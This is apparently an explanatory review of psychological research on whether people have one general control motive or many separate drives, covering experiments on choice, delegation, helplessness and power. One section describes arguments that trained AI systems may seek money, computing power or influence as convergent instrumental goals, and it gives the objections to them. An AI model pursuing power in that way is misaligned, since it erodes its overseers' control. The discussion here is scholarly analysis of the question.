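# Psychological evidence on whether humans have one general control motive or many drives

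## What would it mean to have one control motive rather than many drives?

People seek choice, freedom from being told what to do, influence over others, money, safety, food and company. Psychologists explain such behaviour by motives, which are lasting dispositions to seek a certain kind of outcome and find it rewarding. They disagree about how many motives are needed to explain these desires. Some hold that several of them, especially the desires for choice and influence, come from a single motive for control. Others hold that each desire comes from its own drive, meaning a motive with its own trigger and point of satisfaction. Thirst is the standard example of a drive, since a shortage of water triggers it and drinking satisfies it.

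Early research on motivation dealt mostly with bodily drives such as hunger and sex. Psychologists later extended the idea to achievement, belonging, status and competence, which have no obvious bodily signs, and it became hard to tell whether two similar motives were really distinct. Dubois, Inesi and colleagues (2011), in *Power and Choice*, argue for merging two motives because power over other people and choice in one's own life both rest on a sense of personal control. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, instead count three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (satisfying ties to other people). They class power with wealth and fame as an "extrinsic" life goal, which satisfies the basic needs less directly. The two accounts do not quite conflict, because a motive is something people seek, while a need in Ryan and Deci's sense is an experience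 people must have to function well, whether or not they seek it.

### A promotion, a free hand or a pay rise

Suppose an employer offers a worker one of three things: a promotion that puts six people under her, a free choice of tasks, or a pay rise. She would like all of them. If one control motive lies behind the three wishes, getting any one of them should weaken her desire for the other two, much as eating bread reduces a desire for rice. If the wishes come from separate drives, being free to choose her tasks should not reduce her desire to lead a team.

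She may also fit neither picture, because she may want none of the three for its own sake. Perhaps her mother needs expensive care, and she wants the pay rise to cover it and the promotion because her firm seldom lays off managers. Philosophers would call the care her final goal, which she wants for itself, and the money and promotion instrumental goals, which she wants for what they lead to. Her wishes for money and rank might then rise and fall together as her mother's health changed, without any motive for control.

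Outward behaviour often doesn't distinguish these cases. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that people usually gather far more resources than they biologically need, and that much of the excess serves social ends such as status, mates, friends and influence. For example, someone who loves money for itself may save at the same rate as someone who wants to impress a potential partner.

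### Control, autonomy, power over others and general power

The field's terms are easy to confuse. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than 100 terms related to control and sorted them partly by whether they refer to the control a person actually has, the control they believe they have, or the experience of exercising it. Four terms are enough for the question here, as long as they are kept distinct.

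Control is the ability to make outcomes depend on one's own actions. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, a study of mildly depressed and nondepressed volunteers, describes the usual laboratory method, in which experimenters count how often an outcome follows an action and how often it occurs without one. If a light comes on after 75 per cent of button presses and in 25 per cent of the intervals without a press, pressing raises the chance by 50 percentage points. If both figures are 75 per cent, the person has no control over the light, however often it comes on. People do not always notice the difference. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, concludes that the sense of control draws on the opportunity to choose and the rate of reward as well as on the actual link between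 action and outcome. Control can also be very narrow. A prisoner with a working light switch in his cell controls the light completely but has almost none of the other three goods.

Autonomy ordinarily means freedom from direction by others. Someone who picks her own lottery numbers has autonomy but no control over the draw. In self-determination theory, autonomy means the experience of endorsing what one does. Ryan and Deci separate this sharply from independence, so a person can be "autonomously dependent" on a partner. A patient who gladly leaves every decision to a trusted doctor is autonomous in their sense but not in the ordinary one. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments on "autonomy", which may concern either sense.

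Power over others is the ability to determine what other people do or what happens to them. The power motive is the wish for this ability. *Power motivation revisited* (Winter, 1992) defines it as the desire to have impact on other people, to affect their behaviour or emotions. This definition includes inspiring and nurturing people as well as coercing them. It excludes rank, skill at using power and the feeling of being powerful, all of which a person may have without the desire. Strictly, power over others is a special case of control, because what other people do is one kind of outcome. But a person can have power over others and little control over their own life. For example, a sergeant who passes on orders from above can make thirty soldiers march at dawn, but has to march with them.

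Some evidence suggests that the sergeant's position is not unusual. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, combined new data from 298 students with data from 498 participants in earlier experiments. Each participant recalled an episode, such as having control over somebody or being under somebody's control, and rated how much influence and how much autonomy it had involved. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants did not rate episodes of high influence over others as significantly more autonomous than episodes of low influence. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.77, so a moderate effect remains possible. The autonomy ratings also covered how much control people had over what happened to them, so they mixed autonomy with control as defined above.

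General power is the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Money is a familiar source of it. A rich conscript commands nobody, but he can do more with the rest of his life than a poorer officer can. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) defines general power mathematically. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes, and an agent's situation determines which lotteries it can bring about by making and carrying out plans. In the simplest version of the definition, one situation confers more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does and at least one more. Survival usually confers more power than death, because a dead agent can bring about only one lottery, which a living agent could generally also bring about by doing nothing. Free information may not add lotteries, but it never removes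 any, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

This definition cannot always rank the worker's options. An unconditional pay rise adds to her general power because it lets her do everything she could do before, and more. A promotion that gives her a team but takes away her free afternoons opens some possibilities and closes others, and neither set contains the other. Tarsney tries looser definitions, but proves that any ranking by power that agents with randomly drawn final goals would tend to follow must leave some pairs of options unranked. "She wants general power" is therefore an incomplete description of her motive, because it doesn't determine whether she should prefer the team or the afternoons. A mind that wanted power as such would need some further way to weigh one kind against another.

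### Three kinds of unity

People who trace many wishes to a single source may have in mind a final goal, a scale of value or an ability. Only a shared final goal would amount to one control motive.

If the worker's three wishes share a final goal, she wants the promotion, the freedom to work her own way and the money because each gives her control, and she wants control for its own sake. She can have other final goals too, such as satisfying hunger, so finding that hunger is a separate drive would not refute the claim that one control motive lies behind the three wishes.

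A common scale of value is a single internal measure on which a mind compares different rewards. Anyone who has to choose between a drink and a conversation needs some way of comparing them. (A later section covers how far the human brain has such a scale.) But an agent can score water, friendship and fame on one scale and still want each for its own sake. In Tarsney's model, for example, agents assign a single number, a utility, to every final outcome and choose the option with the highest expected utility, and the model allows them to rank outcomes in any order.

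The remaining candidate is a general ability to learn and plan. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A person can use the same ability to find water or to get a promotion. A mind with twenty drives and one planner would look rather unified from outside, especially if its plans for satisfying most of those drives involved getting money.

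### Four tests and their weaknesses

The worker's case suggests a substitution test. If getting one good reduces the wish for another, the two probably serve the same motive. Dubois and colleagues based their experiments on this idea. They predicted that people short of power would want more choice, that people short of choice would want more power, and that gaining the second after the first would bring diminishing returns. The test's weakness is that real goods come in bundles. In *Power Corrupts, but Control Doesn't*, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues hold that people seek high positions to satisfy a need for personal control and not to gain influence over others. If this is right, a promotion may reduce the wish for autonomy simply because it brings autonomy, which would be little evidence that influence over others serves the same motive.

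Another test is whether people who want influence more than most also want choice and money more than most, as they should if one motive lies behind all three wishes. In a survey by Leach and colleagues of 266 students, most of them women, the sense of having influence over others correlated with the sense of controlling one's own life at 0.21, which means that one accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The students reported how much influence and control they felt they had, not how much they wanted, so this is only indirect evidence about motives. Even a high correlation between wishes would not show that they come from one motive, because two separate motives can share a cause. For example, hunger and thirst are separate drives, but running long distances increases both.

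A more biological test is whether each wish has its own regulation in the body or brain. Thirst does, since particular signals start and stop it and food does not satisfy it. Separate machinery of this kind for choice, influence and money would be strong evidence against a single control motive. Shared machinery would be weaker evidence for one than it might seem. Ly and colleagues describe experiments in which the mere prospect of choosing activates circuits linking the cortex with the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is central to reward. Those circuits take part in reward processing generally, so we would expect overlap there if choice were rewarding in any way. The overlap therefore leaves open whether the wish to choose is the same motive as the wish for influence.

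The last test is whether the worker seeks power in a new situation. Suppose her firm sets up a committee to decide budgets, and she has never been rewarded for having a seat on anything like it. If she wants a seat at once, habit cannot be the reason. She might have a motive aimed at power itself, but a good planner without one would also want the seat, having worked out what budgets can do for her other aims. Bostrom remarks that one would not normally credit people with a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although filing averts trouble that would get in the way of most other goals. People file even the first time, with no history of reward. The test would favour a power motive only if the worker wanted the seat even when she could see that it led to nothing else she cared about, and such situations are hard to arrange.

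### Why AI researchers ask the same question

Bostrom uses the term convergent instrumental goals for means, such as resources and survival, that help with most final goals. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, whatever else they want. Tarsney's model supports part of this, since an agent whose final goals are drawn at random is more likely than not to choose a situation that gives it strictly more options, meaning a larger set of lotteries. An AI system trained for a different purpose might therefore come to seek money, computing power or influence over people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue something useful for one of its goals, because it has many goals at once. He writes that money would help with much that he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. On Tarsney's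 reading, the philosopher Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power-seeking among them. Researchers also dispute how a trained system would represent what it sought. It might hold resources, survival and influence together as one goal called power, learn them as several separate goals, or hold none of them as goals and work out when it needed each. Human beings are an obvious case to compare, because they also learn, plan and seek all of these things.

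## Do people and animals value control for its own sake?

If one control motive underlies many human wishes, people should want control even where it gets them nothing else. Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether they do, because control is usually useful. A woman who won't let her husband drive may enjoy being in charge of the car, or she may be the better driver. Experimenters have therefore tried to remove the practical benefit of control and see whether subjects still want it.

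### The case for a basic motive

The psychologist Robert White argued in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959) that bodily drives such as hunger, thirst and sex could not explain play and exploration. Monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles that held no food. Infants explored and handled things mostly when they were fed and comfortable, which is when bodily drives should leave them idle. White proposed a further motive, effectance, the wish to have effects on one's surroundings. Acting on it is immediately rewarding because it brings a feeling of efficacy, and it is useful later because the animal learns what it can do with the things it explores.

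Curiosity could also explain much of the behaviour that White attributed to effectance, because a monkey that opens a latch both makes something happen and finds out how the latch works. White also thought that effectance was undifferentiated only in early childhood, and that experience later divided it into several adult motives, such as mastery and achievement.

Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz made a broader claim in *A Life-Span Theory of Control* (1995). They argued that people in every culture strive throughout life for primary control, which means changing the world to suit their wishes, although their capacity for it declines in old age. Secondary control means changing one's wishes or expectations to suit the world. An old man who can no longer climb his stairs might use primary control by moving his bed to the ground floor, and secondary control by telling himself that he never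 liked the view from upstairs. On their theory, secondary control mainly protects his motivation for the things he can still change. Even if the striving for primary control is universal, it could come from many motives. People with a dozen separate drives would also try to change their surroundings in every culture, because they could satisfy few of those drives in any other way.

Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue in *Born to Choose* that the desire for control is innate, since it appears in animals and in infants too young to have learned that their society prizes autonomy (a later section covers the infant experiments). They also collect evidence that losing control is harmful. Physical restraint gives rodents stomach ulcers even when it doesn't injure them in any other way. In captivity, species with large natural ranges pace more and lose more of their young than species with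 small ranges, a pattern that doesn't appear in the wild.

Some of this evidence doesn't distinguish a general control motive from many separate drives. A restrained rat can't groom, explore or flee, and it has also lost control in general, so it would be just as distressed if each of those activities had its own drive. Leotti and colleagues have stronger evidence in the finding that people and animals prefer to have a choice even when choosing brings no better reward.

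### Choosing when choice pays nothing extra

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, tested this preference with a two-stage task. In the first stage, participants picked either a "free" or a "forced" option. The free option let them choose between two abstract images in the second stage, while the forced option required them to select the image the computer indicated. Each image had a fixed probability of producing a reward, shown as a large green euro sign. Participants spent dozens of practice trials learning these probabilities before they began choosing between free and forced.

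In the first experiment, with 58 adults, the better image in the free option produced a reward exactly as often as the forced image. Participants took the free option in 64 per cent of trials, and this figure hardly changed when the researchers raised the probability of reward from 50 per cent to certainty. In the certain condition, participants won on every forced trial but on 98.9 per cent of free trials, because they occasionally picked the wrong image.

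A second experiment measured how much extra reward would offset the preference. The better free image gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, while the forced image's rate rose from 75 to 85 to 95 per cent. The share of free selections fell from 68 to 49 to 39 per cent. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have been indifferent when the forced image gave a reward 88 per cent of the time, about 17 per cent more often than the free one.

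Several other explanations predict a preference for choice, and the design tells against most of them:

- Curiosity or exploration should fade once people know what each image pays. Participants had learned this in practice, yet they preferred the free option from the start of the test and went on preferring it.
- People often come to like an option better after choosing it over a close rival. This could inflate the value of the free option when the two images pay about equally, but not when one always pays and the other never does.
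- A learner who judges the free option by the better of two noisy estimates will tend to overrate it, because the higher estimate is more likely to be too high. With certain rewards there is no noise to cause the error.
- A taste for variety should favour whichever option leads to more varied results. In a third experiment the forced option led to a random selection between two images, which gave it at least as much variety, and people still took the free option 69 per cent of the time.

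There is stronger evidence that the preference exists than there is for its size. Participants received 40 euros and understood that ten of these depended on performing the trials correctly, but each green euro sign did not add a fixed sum to their pay. Munuera and colleagues accept that large enough direct payments might abolish the preference. The preference also varied between people. The choices of about 28 per cent of the first group fitted a model in which people give weight to the worst possible outcome of choosing, and these participants took the free option less often as the penalty for a wrong choice grew.

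### A price for keeping a decision

Economists have tested the same idea with real money and a decision that affects somebody else. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) gave some participants, called principals, the right to run a small project. Whoever held the right picked one of two versions of the project and paid for "effort", a number that set its percentage chance of success. A principal could keep the right or give it to another participant, the agent. To decide, she stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up the right, without knowing what effort the agent had already chosen. At that minimum, keeping the right and delegating it are equally attractive to her.

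At that point, each course amounts to a lottery over money. If deciding has some value of its own, then:

value of the lottery from keeping + value of deciding = value of the lottery from delegating.

In one of their games, success pays the principal 220 points if she picks the version she prefers and 190 if the agent picks his, and failure pays her 100 either way. Suppose that if she keeps the right to decide, she would choose an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She then has a 60 per cent chance of 184 points and a 40 per cent chance of 64, an average of 136. The agent bears the cost of his own effort, so delegating to one whose effort is 40 gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100, which also averages 136. If she cared only about her average earnings, she would therefore set the minimum effort at 40. If she instead sets it at 60, where delegating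 would bring her 154 points on average, she values deciding at 18 points, or about 13 per cent of the 136 she would average by keeping the right.

People also care about risk and about what the other person gets, so comparing average payoffs is not enough. The researchers therefore turned each principal's own decisions into lotteries and later asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each one, without saying where the lotteries came from. Across 69 principals, the lotteries from delegating were worth 16.7 per cent more than the lotteries from keeping the decision, and 83 per cent of principals put a positive value on deciding. When the researchers doubled the stakes, that value roughly doubled. The journal version (Bartling and colleagues, 2014) still concludes that the large majority valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

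The similarity between the 16.7 per cent and the 17 per cent of Munuera and colleagues is probably a coincidence. The first figure compares sums of money, and the second compares frequencies of reward that did not translate directly into pay. Even within the 2013 data, the size of the difference depends on the measure, because the average payoffs of the two kinds of lottery differed by only 7.1 per cent.

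Bartling and colleagues also asked what principals would pay to roll the dice that settled their lotteries, and 91 per cent would pay nothing. So people who gave up money to make a decision generally did not give up money for a merely physical part in the outcome. The experiment leaves open what they did value. A principal may like deciding, or she may dislike being subject to somebody else's decision, and both would raise the minimum effort she demands. (The next section covers experiments that try to separate such motives.)

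### Is it choice or control that people want?

People can have a choice without having control. In the third experiment of Munuera and colleagues, every image gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, so participants' choices could not change their chance of a reward. Those who still took the free option wanted to pick, or perhaps felt that picking gave them control.

The researchers then weakened the link between pressing a key and getting the image. In some blocks the computer swapped the selected image for the other one on 15 or 30 per cent of trials. If people wanted the free option because it gave them control, they should have wanted it less in these blocks. The preference fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, and neither fall was statistically significant. One sign that control mattered was that people who had just taken the forced option were slower to return to the free one when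 swaps were common. Munuera and colleagues suggest that people who had chosen freely kept choosing to hold on to a sense of control. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test with these data because it can explain either a fall in the preference or its persistence.

*Autonomy in learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, people remembered objects better when they had been able to choose, even when the object that appeared was not the one they had selected.

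Other experiments suggest that actual control matters more. In Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, students played a game in which they charged weapons by tapping a key as fast as they could, and some weapons needed more taps than others. In one condition, students could choose between an easy weapon and a hard one. In another, they chose between two weapons that needed about equal effort, so they had no real control over how hard they had to work. When the game demanded effort, this second kind of choice did not reliably raise motivation by itself, but it did after students had come to associate it with the first kind. This suggests that people may value trivial choices partly because meaningful choices have benefited them in the past.

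Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, separated choice from control more directly. Participants picked one of two virtual gambling rooms, each with two gambles that produced coloured tokens in known proportions. Rooms differed in whether the player chose between the gambles or the computer alternated between them, and in whether the two gambles produced the same mix of colours or different mixes. Players had control over the colours only in rooms with both free choice and different mixes. Earlier studies had found that healthy adults prefer such rooms to rooms with free choice alone. Among 133 people with a history of drug or alcohol use, this preference was clear in those who had abstained for at least three months but not in current users. The study compared different people, so we cannot tell whether drug use weakens the preference or whether people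 with a strong preference find it easier to stop.

This design reintroduces a practical reason for wanting control. Participants learned what each colour was worth only after they had entered a room, and a player who can switch between colours can use that information. The researchers arranged the payoffs so that rooms with control did not pay more on average, but a sensible participant would still have expected control to help. Giovanni and Liljeholm think natural wants work in much the same way. A person who is hungry now may be thirsty in an hour, so a place where different actions bring different things is worth more to her than one where every action brings bread. A taste for control could then have evolved because people have many changing drives, and it would exist alongside them.

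### Animals that prefer to choose

Animals are a useful comparison because they have not been taught to value freedom. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) reviews experiments in which pigeons, rats and monkeys preferred having two options to having one, even though the reward was the same. In the most careful experiment, capuchin and rhesus monkeys did sets of computer tasks. They could select one icon to choose the order of the tasks or another to have the computer set it, and they preferred to choose. They still did when the computer used an order the monkey had chosen before, so choosing did not get them an order they liked better.

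In a related experiment, capuchins performed better on tasks when they chose the order than when they were assigned one that, again, matched their preferences. These monkeys already lived in enriched quarters with plenty of other choices, so boredom with an empty cage is not a good explanation. But they may have learned to value choosing. An animal that repeatedly finds more fruit on two branches than on one may come to like having options. The preference would then be real and lasting, but it would have grown out of the drive for food. Experiments on adult animals cannot easily rule this out, because every adult animal has had years in which choices brought rewards.

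Studies of animal welfare are harder to interpret. When zookeepers gave polar bears access to private dens, the bears showed fewer repetitive movements and more social play, although they used the dens only 2 per cent more of the time. Englund and Cronin attribute the benefit to having the choice. But the bears may also have benefited from having a den available for the rare times they needed it, and a drive for safety would then be enough to explain the calmer behaviour.

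### What helplessness experiments add

The best-known experiments on control studied what happens when animals lack it. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received shocks at the same times and for just as long, but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. The researchers later put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to escape as easily as dogs that had received none, while most of the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

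Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, and called this learned helplessness. In 2016 they reversed this account. They proposed that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that an animal that can control the shock detects that control and suppresses the reaction.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews evidence on how control changes the effects of shock, most of it from male rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. Shock excites neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, which release serotonin in parts of the brain that govern fear and escape. Control activates the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which reduces this response. When researchers silenced this part of the cortex, rats still turned the wheel as efficiently but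 later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated it during inescapable shocks, rats later behaved as if they had been able to control the shocks.

Rats that had controlled a shock coped better a week later with a different kind of stress, defeat by another rat, in a different room on a different floor. Rats that had this experience in adolescence still benefited as adults, 56 days later. This suggests that some part of the brain registers control regardless of what the animal controls, and it is probably the best biological evidence for a general mechanism.

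The evidence has two weaknesses as support for a control motive. First, the protection depends on more than having control. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did but gained no protection, apparently because they relied more on a brain system for habits than on the one that tracks what actions achieve. Second, several bodily reactions don't fit, and the findings on stress hormones conflict. Leotti and colleagues write that control over a stressor inhibits the release of these hormones, and Englund and Cronin describe monkeys whose cortisol stayed near normal when they could switch off a noise. But Baratta and colleagues report that rats' hormonal response is equally large with or without control.

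The other weakness, which matters more here, is that a rat turns the wheel to stop the shock, so its behaviour doesn't show that it wants control for its own sake. The experiments show how control affects the animal, which makes control resemble a need in Ryan and Deci's sense more than a motive. Human studies also examine the effects of control. In a 2021 experiment, *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people grew passive after repeated events they could not control and recovered once they had control again. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, review evidence linking perceived control to greater activity in prefrontal regions in people too. Neither finding shows how much people would give up to have control.

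Leotti and colleagues also cite a 1976 nursing home study by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin as evidence that a single opportunity to choose can affect how long people live. Residents of one floor heard a talk about their own responsibility for their lives, chose a plant to look after and picked an evening to see a film. Residents of another floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. The first group became happier and more active. A follow-up after eighteen months reported that 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group.

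Rodin and Langer had miscalculated the significance of that last difference, and their published correction describes it as only marginal. If the treatment had no effect on survival, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eleven. The researchers also assigned whole floors to each treatment, so differences between the floors, such as kinder nurses, could have contributed. The study is reasonable evidence that a package of encouragement, responsibility and small choices improved mood, but weak evidence that control prolongs life.

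### When people hand control away

People often delegate decisions, so they don't value control above everything else. In *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2022) tested when people delegate. They had 77 students draw cards worth between one and nine dollars from four decks, under two automated managers. One manager invited students to choose a deck, while the other named a deck and made them repeat the trial until they obeyed. In the easy version, one deck was clearly the best. In the hard version, high pay depended on a sequence of nine draws, which none of the students learned.

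When students chose for themselves, they averaged $6.13 in the easy version and $3.84 in the hard one, while the bossy manager earned about $5.71 in both. After the easy version, 85 per cent said they would rather work again with the manager who let them choose, compared with 44 per cent after the hard version. Students felt less capable in the hard version, and the change in how secure they felt with each manager helped explain the change in preference.

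This result is compatible with a control motive, because in the hard version the students had a choice but almost no control. They could not work out how their draws affected their pay. Similarly, in an older experiment that DeCaro and colleagues describe, people could prevent a painful shock by reacting quickly. Those who were fast wanted to do it themselves, and the others left it to a faster partner. People give up little control when they hand over a task they cannot do. The 44 per cent are more surprising, since they preferred a manager under whom they had earned about a third less. However, their answer did not affect their pay, as they were only saying whom they would choose if they did the task again. They may also have been rejecting the other manager's rudeness ("Always do as I say").

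People also avoid choices that are unpleasant to make. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues cite evidence that choosing is less appealing when it takes effort, when all the options are losses or when it arouses bad feelings. Some people will even delegate a decision to avoid responsibility for it. Bartling and colleagues mention an experiment in which some participants let another person with the same financial interests choose between a fair and an unfair division of money. These findings are compatible with a control motive, but they mean that any such motive is one consideration among several, and that people often give up control for fairly small benefits.

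### Control over what?

The experiments make it likely that many people, and some other animals, value choosing beyond what it gets them. The evidence that they value control itself is weaker, because they sometimes prefer to choose even when their choice doesn't affect the outcome. Neither finding would show that wanting to pick an image on a screen oneself comes from the same motive as wanting rank, money or influence.

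The researchers checked whether the preference was stable within a person, but only across very similar tasks. In Munuera and colleagues' study, participants' preference for the free option in the second experiment correlated at 0.54 with their preference in the third. Bartling and colleagues found moderate consistency across their ten games, all involving the same kind of project. People with a lasting taste for making their own decisions would show this consistency even if they had no interest in directing others.

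Bartling and colleagues found a result that counts more directly against a single motive. They varied how far the principal's interests conflicted with the agent's, reasoning that if people valued decision rights as power over somebody else, they should value them most when the other person wanted something different. Instead, principals valued deciding more when both parties wanted much the same thing, perhaps because it is more comfortable to make a decision that also suits the other person. The principals do not seem to have wanted the power to get their way against opposition. To learn whether what they did want has anything in common with that power, an experimenter would have to give people one of the two and see whether they then wanted less of the other.

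## Does gaining one kind of control reduce the wish for another?

The substitution test is the most direct way to find out whether the desires for influence over others and for freedom in one's own affairs come from one motive. Psychologists have given people either influence or freedom, or taken it away, and measured how much they then wanted the other.

A positive result is hard to interpret because having no power is also unpleasant. Someone in a bad mood may want a wide choice of ice cream to feel better, as she might want a hot bath, rather than to regain control. The table shows which results each explanation predicts.

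| Possible result | One control motive | Separate drives | A shared bad mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lack influence want more autonomy | Yes | No | Yes |
| People who lack autonomy want a position of power | Yes | Only as a means to autonomy | Yes |
| People who gain influence want less autonomy | Yes | No | Yes, if influence cheers them up |
| People who lack influence also want unrelated treats | No | No | Yes |

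### Bosses, employees and ice cream

Dubois and colleagues ran six experiments on power and choice. *It's All About Control*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary for general readers, describes one in which participants read a description of a boss or an employee and imagined how they would feel in that role. They then learned they could buy ice cream or eyeglasses from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. Those who had imagined being the employee were more willing to drive farther or wait longer for the shop with fifteen options.

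Other experiments tested the reverse effect. People deprived of choice expressed a stronger desire for a high-power position. The researchers also compared people who had power, choice, both or neither. People were content with either one or with both, and distinctly dissatisfied only when they had neither. Dubois and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns, and they call the pattern a threshold effect.

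A single control motive predicts all of these results. The threshold effect looks like the best evidence for it, since the effects of separate drives should add up. For example, a meal does not make water less welcome to someone who is both hungry and thirsty. But a ceiling on satisfaction could also explain the threshold effect, because a person who is already fairly content has less room to become more so. A comfortable chair and pleasant music might show the same diminishing returns even though they don't serve a single motive.

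Here too, influence is bundled with autonomy. An employee has no subordinates but also has a boss, so people who imagine being an employee imagine losing both. The loss of autonomy alone could explain why they want more flavours to choose from. In the reverse case, people deprived of choice may want the high-power position for its freedom. That would show only that people short of autonomy want autonomy, which a theory of separate drives also predicts.

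Mood could also explain the result. A shop with fifteen flavours is more likely to stock one that a customer loves, so a person who needs cheering up has a reason to drive there that is unrelated to control. Researchers could test this by offering a treat that involves neither choice nor influence, such as a single excellent ice cream, and seeing whether people who feel powerless will drive just as far for it.

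### Can God or the government make up for lost control?

Some psychologists think substitution extends much further than power and choice. According to the compensatory control theory of Aaron Kay and others, people need to believe the world is orderly. When they lose control over their own lives, they can restore that belief by trusting in a God who controls events, supporting a strong government or seeing patterns in random noise. If this were right, even someone else's control could partly satisfy a person's wish for their own.

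Large replications have not supported the experimental evidence for this theory. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and others, including Kay, published a registered replication with 829 participants from the Netherlands and the United States. They had fixed the methods and analysis in advance. Participants who had thought about lacking control did not believe in a controlling God any more than those who had thought about having it. American participants who generally felt less control over their lives did believe in such a God more, but this could have many causes. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported in the same year that reducing people's sense of control did not make them see more illusory patterns either.

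These failures are a reason for caution about the results on power and choice but do not refute them, because those results concern different outcomes. Researchers in both fields often try to change how much control people feel they have by asking them to imagine or remember a situation, and a few minutes of this may not change a person's motives much. The boss and employee experiment would be more convincing if a large registered replication included an unrelated treat for comparison and found the same result.

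If people have separate drives, those who lack one thing should want that thing in particular, which is a narrower prediction than compensatory control makes. Kennon Sheldon and Alexander Gunz tested this in 2009 with the three needs of self-determination theory: autonomy, competence and relatedness. They reported that people with an unmet need tended to want the corresponding experience. A lonely person, for example, wants company even if she is good at her job. This fits separate drives well, but autonomy and competence, the two needs closest to control, might still partly substitute for each other.

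### Separating influence from autonomy

Joris Lammers and others proposed that people can experience a position of power as influence over others or as autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. They tried to separate the two in nine studies, published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted a desire for power, and gaining autonomy reduced that desire. Neither result held for influence.

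Leach and colleagues, including Lammers, point to two more results from the same work. When people could increase either their autonomy or their influence, they were more likely to choose autonomy. And people who lacked influence did not want autonomy any more than usual. This second result contradicts the single-motive prediction in the first row of the table, that people who lack influence should seek autonomy to make up for it.

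A bad mood doesn't easily explain the difference, since lacking influence should also make people feel worse, though it may hurt less. Leach and colleagues note that losing control over one's own life appears to have far more severe consequences than losing control over other people, so only the loss of autonomy might be painful enough to make people want other things.

The findings of Lammers and others count against the idea that influence and autonomy are interchangeable, but they don't really favour a long list of drives. If people want high positions mainly for the freedom they bring, that may explain why they seek promotion without a separate drive for influence. Someone who believes in a single control motive could also accept the findings and say that autonomy satisfies the motive much better than influence does, because a person's own life contains most of what she cares about. On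 either view, people want influence over others mostly as a means to something else.

The popular idea that power is addictive predicts that people who gain influence will want more of it. Lammers and others surveyed readers of the Dutch magazine *Intermediair* and received around a thousand replies. They concluded that people in senior positions were less hungry for power than people had thought, according to *Power is not addictive*, a report in Tilburg University's magazine *Univers*. This is weak evidence about whether gaining power satisfies the wish for it, because ambitious people are more likely to reach senior positions. Power might reduce their ambition a good deal and still leave them as ambitious as everybody else.

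### Does influence bring freedom?

If people seek influence in order to be free, it matters whether influence makes them feel free. Besides the episodes of influence and autonomy already mentioned, Leach and colleagues had some students describe their last grocery trip as a neutral comparison.

Episodes of influence did not feel more autonomous than grocery shopping, or significantly more autonomous than episodes without influence. The difference from grocery shopping was −0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.69 to 0.51). The grocery comparison deserves less weight than the others because it relies partly on data from a 2009 paper by Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel. Stapel later admitted inventing data for many of his papers.

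Being under somebody's control felt much less autonomous than either having influence (by 1.41 standard deviations) or lacking it (by 1.13). So people can feel quite free without commanding anybody, but they feel unfree when other people control them.

The survey of students by Leach and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Feelings of influence and of control over one's own life were more strongly linked among students who had little of either than among those who had more. Leach and colleagues suggest that influence brings responsibility and scrutiny. A manager, for example, has to consider her staff's wishes and undergo evaluations, which takes away much of the freedom her rank might have given her.

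People deprived of choice may also want power because they expect it to bring autonomy. A clerk whose supervisor decides when she can take her breaks may reasonably see promotion as a way to escape that control, even if she doesn't want to direct anyone else. Leach and colleagues add that people may overestimate the freedom that power brings, because tyrants and overpaid bankers come to mind more easily than leaders weighed down by their duties. If so, people would keep seeking influence for the sake of autonomy even where it brings very little.

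Researchers increasingly measure power over others separately from power over one's own outcomes. *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, a 2025 questionnaire, treats them as two dimensions. But two dimensions of felt power don't establish two motives, because people can distinguish between things they want for the same reason, such as bread and rice.

### Paying for freedom, power or protection from interference

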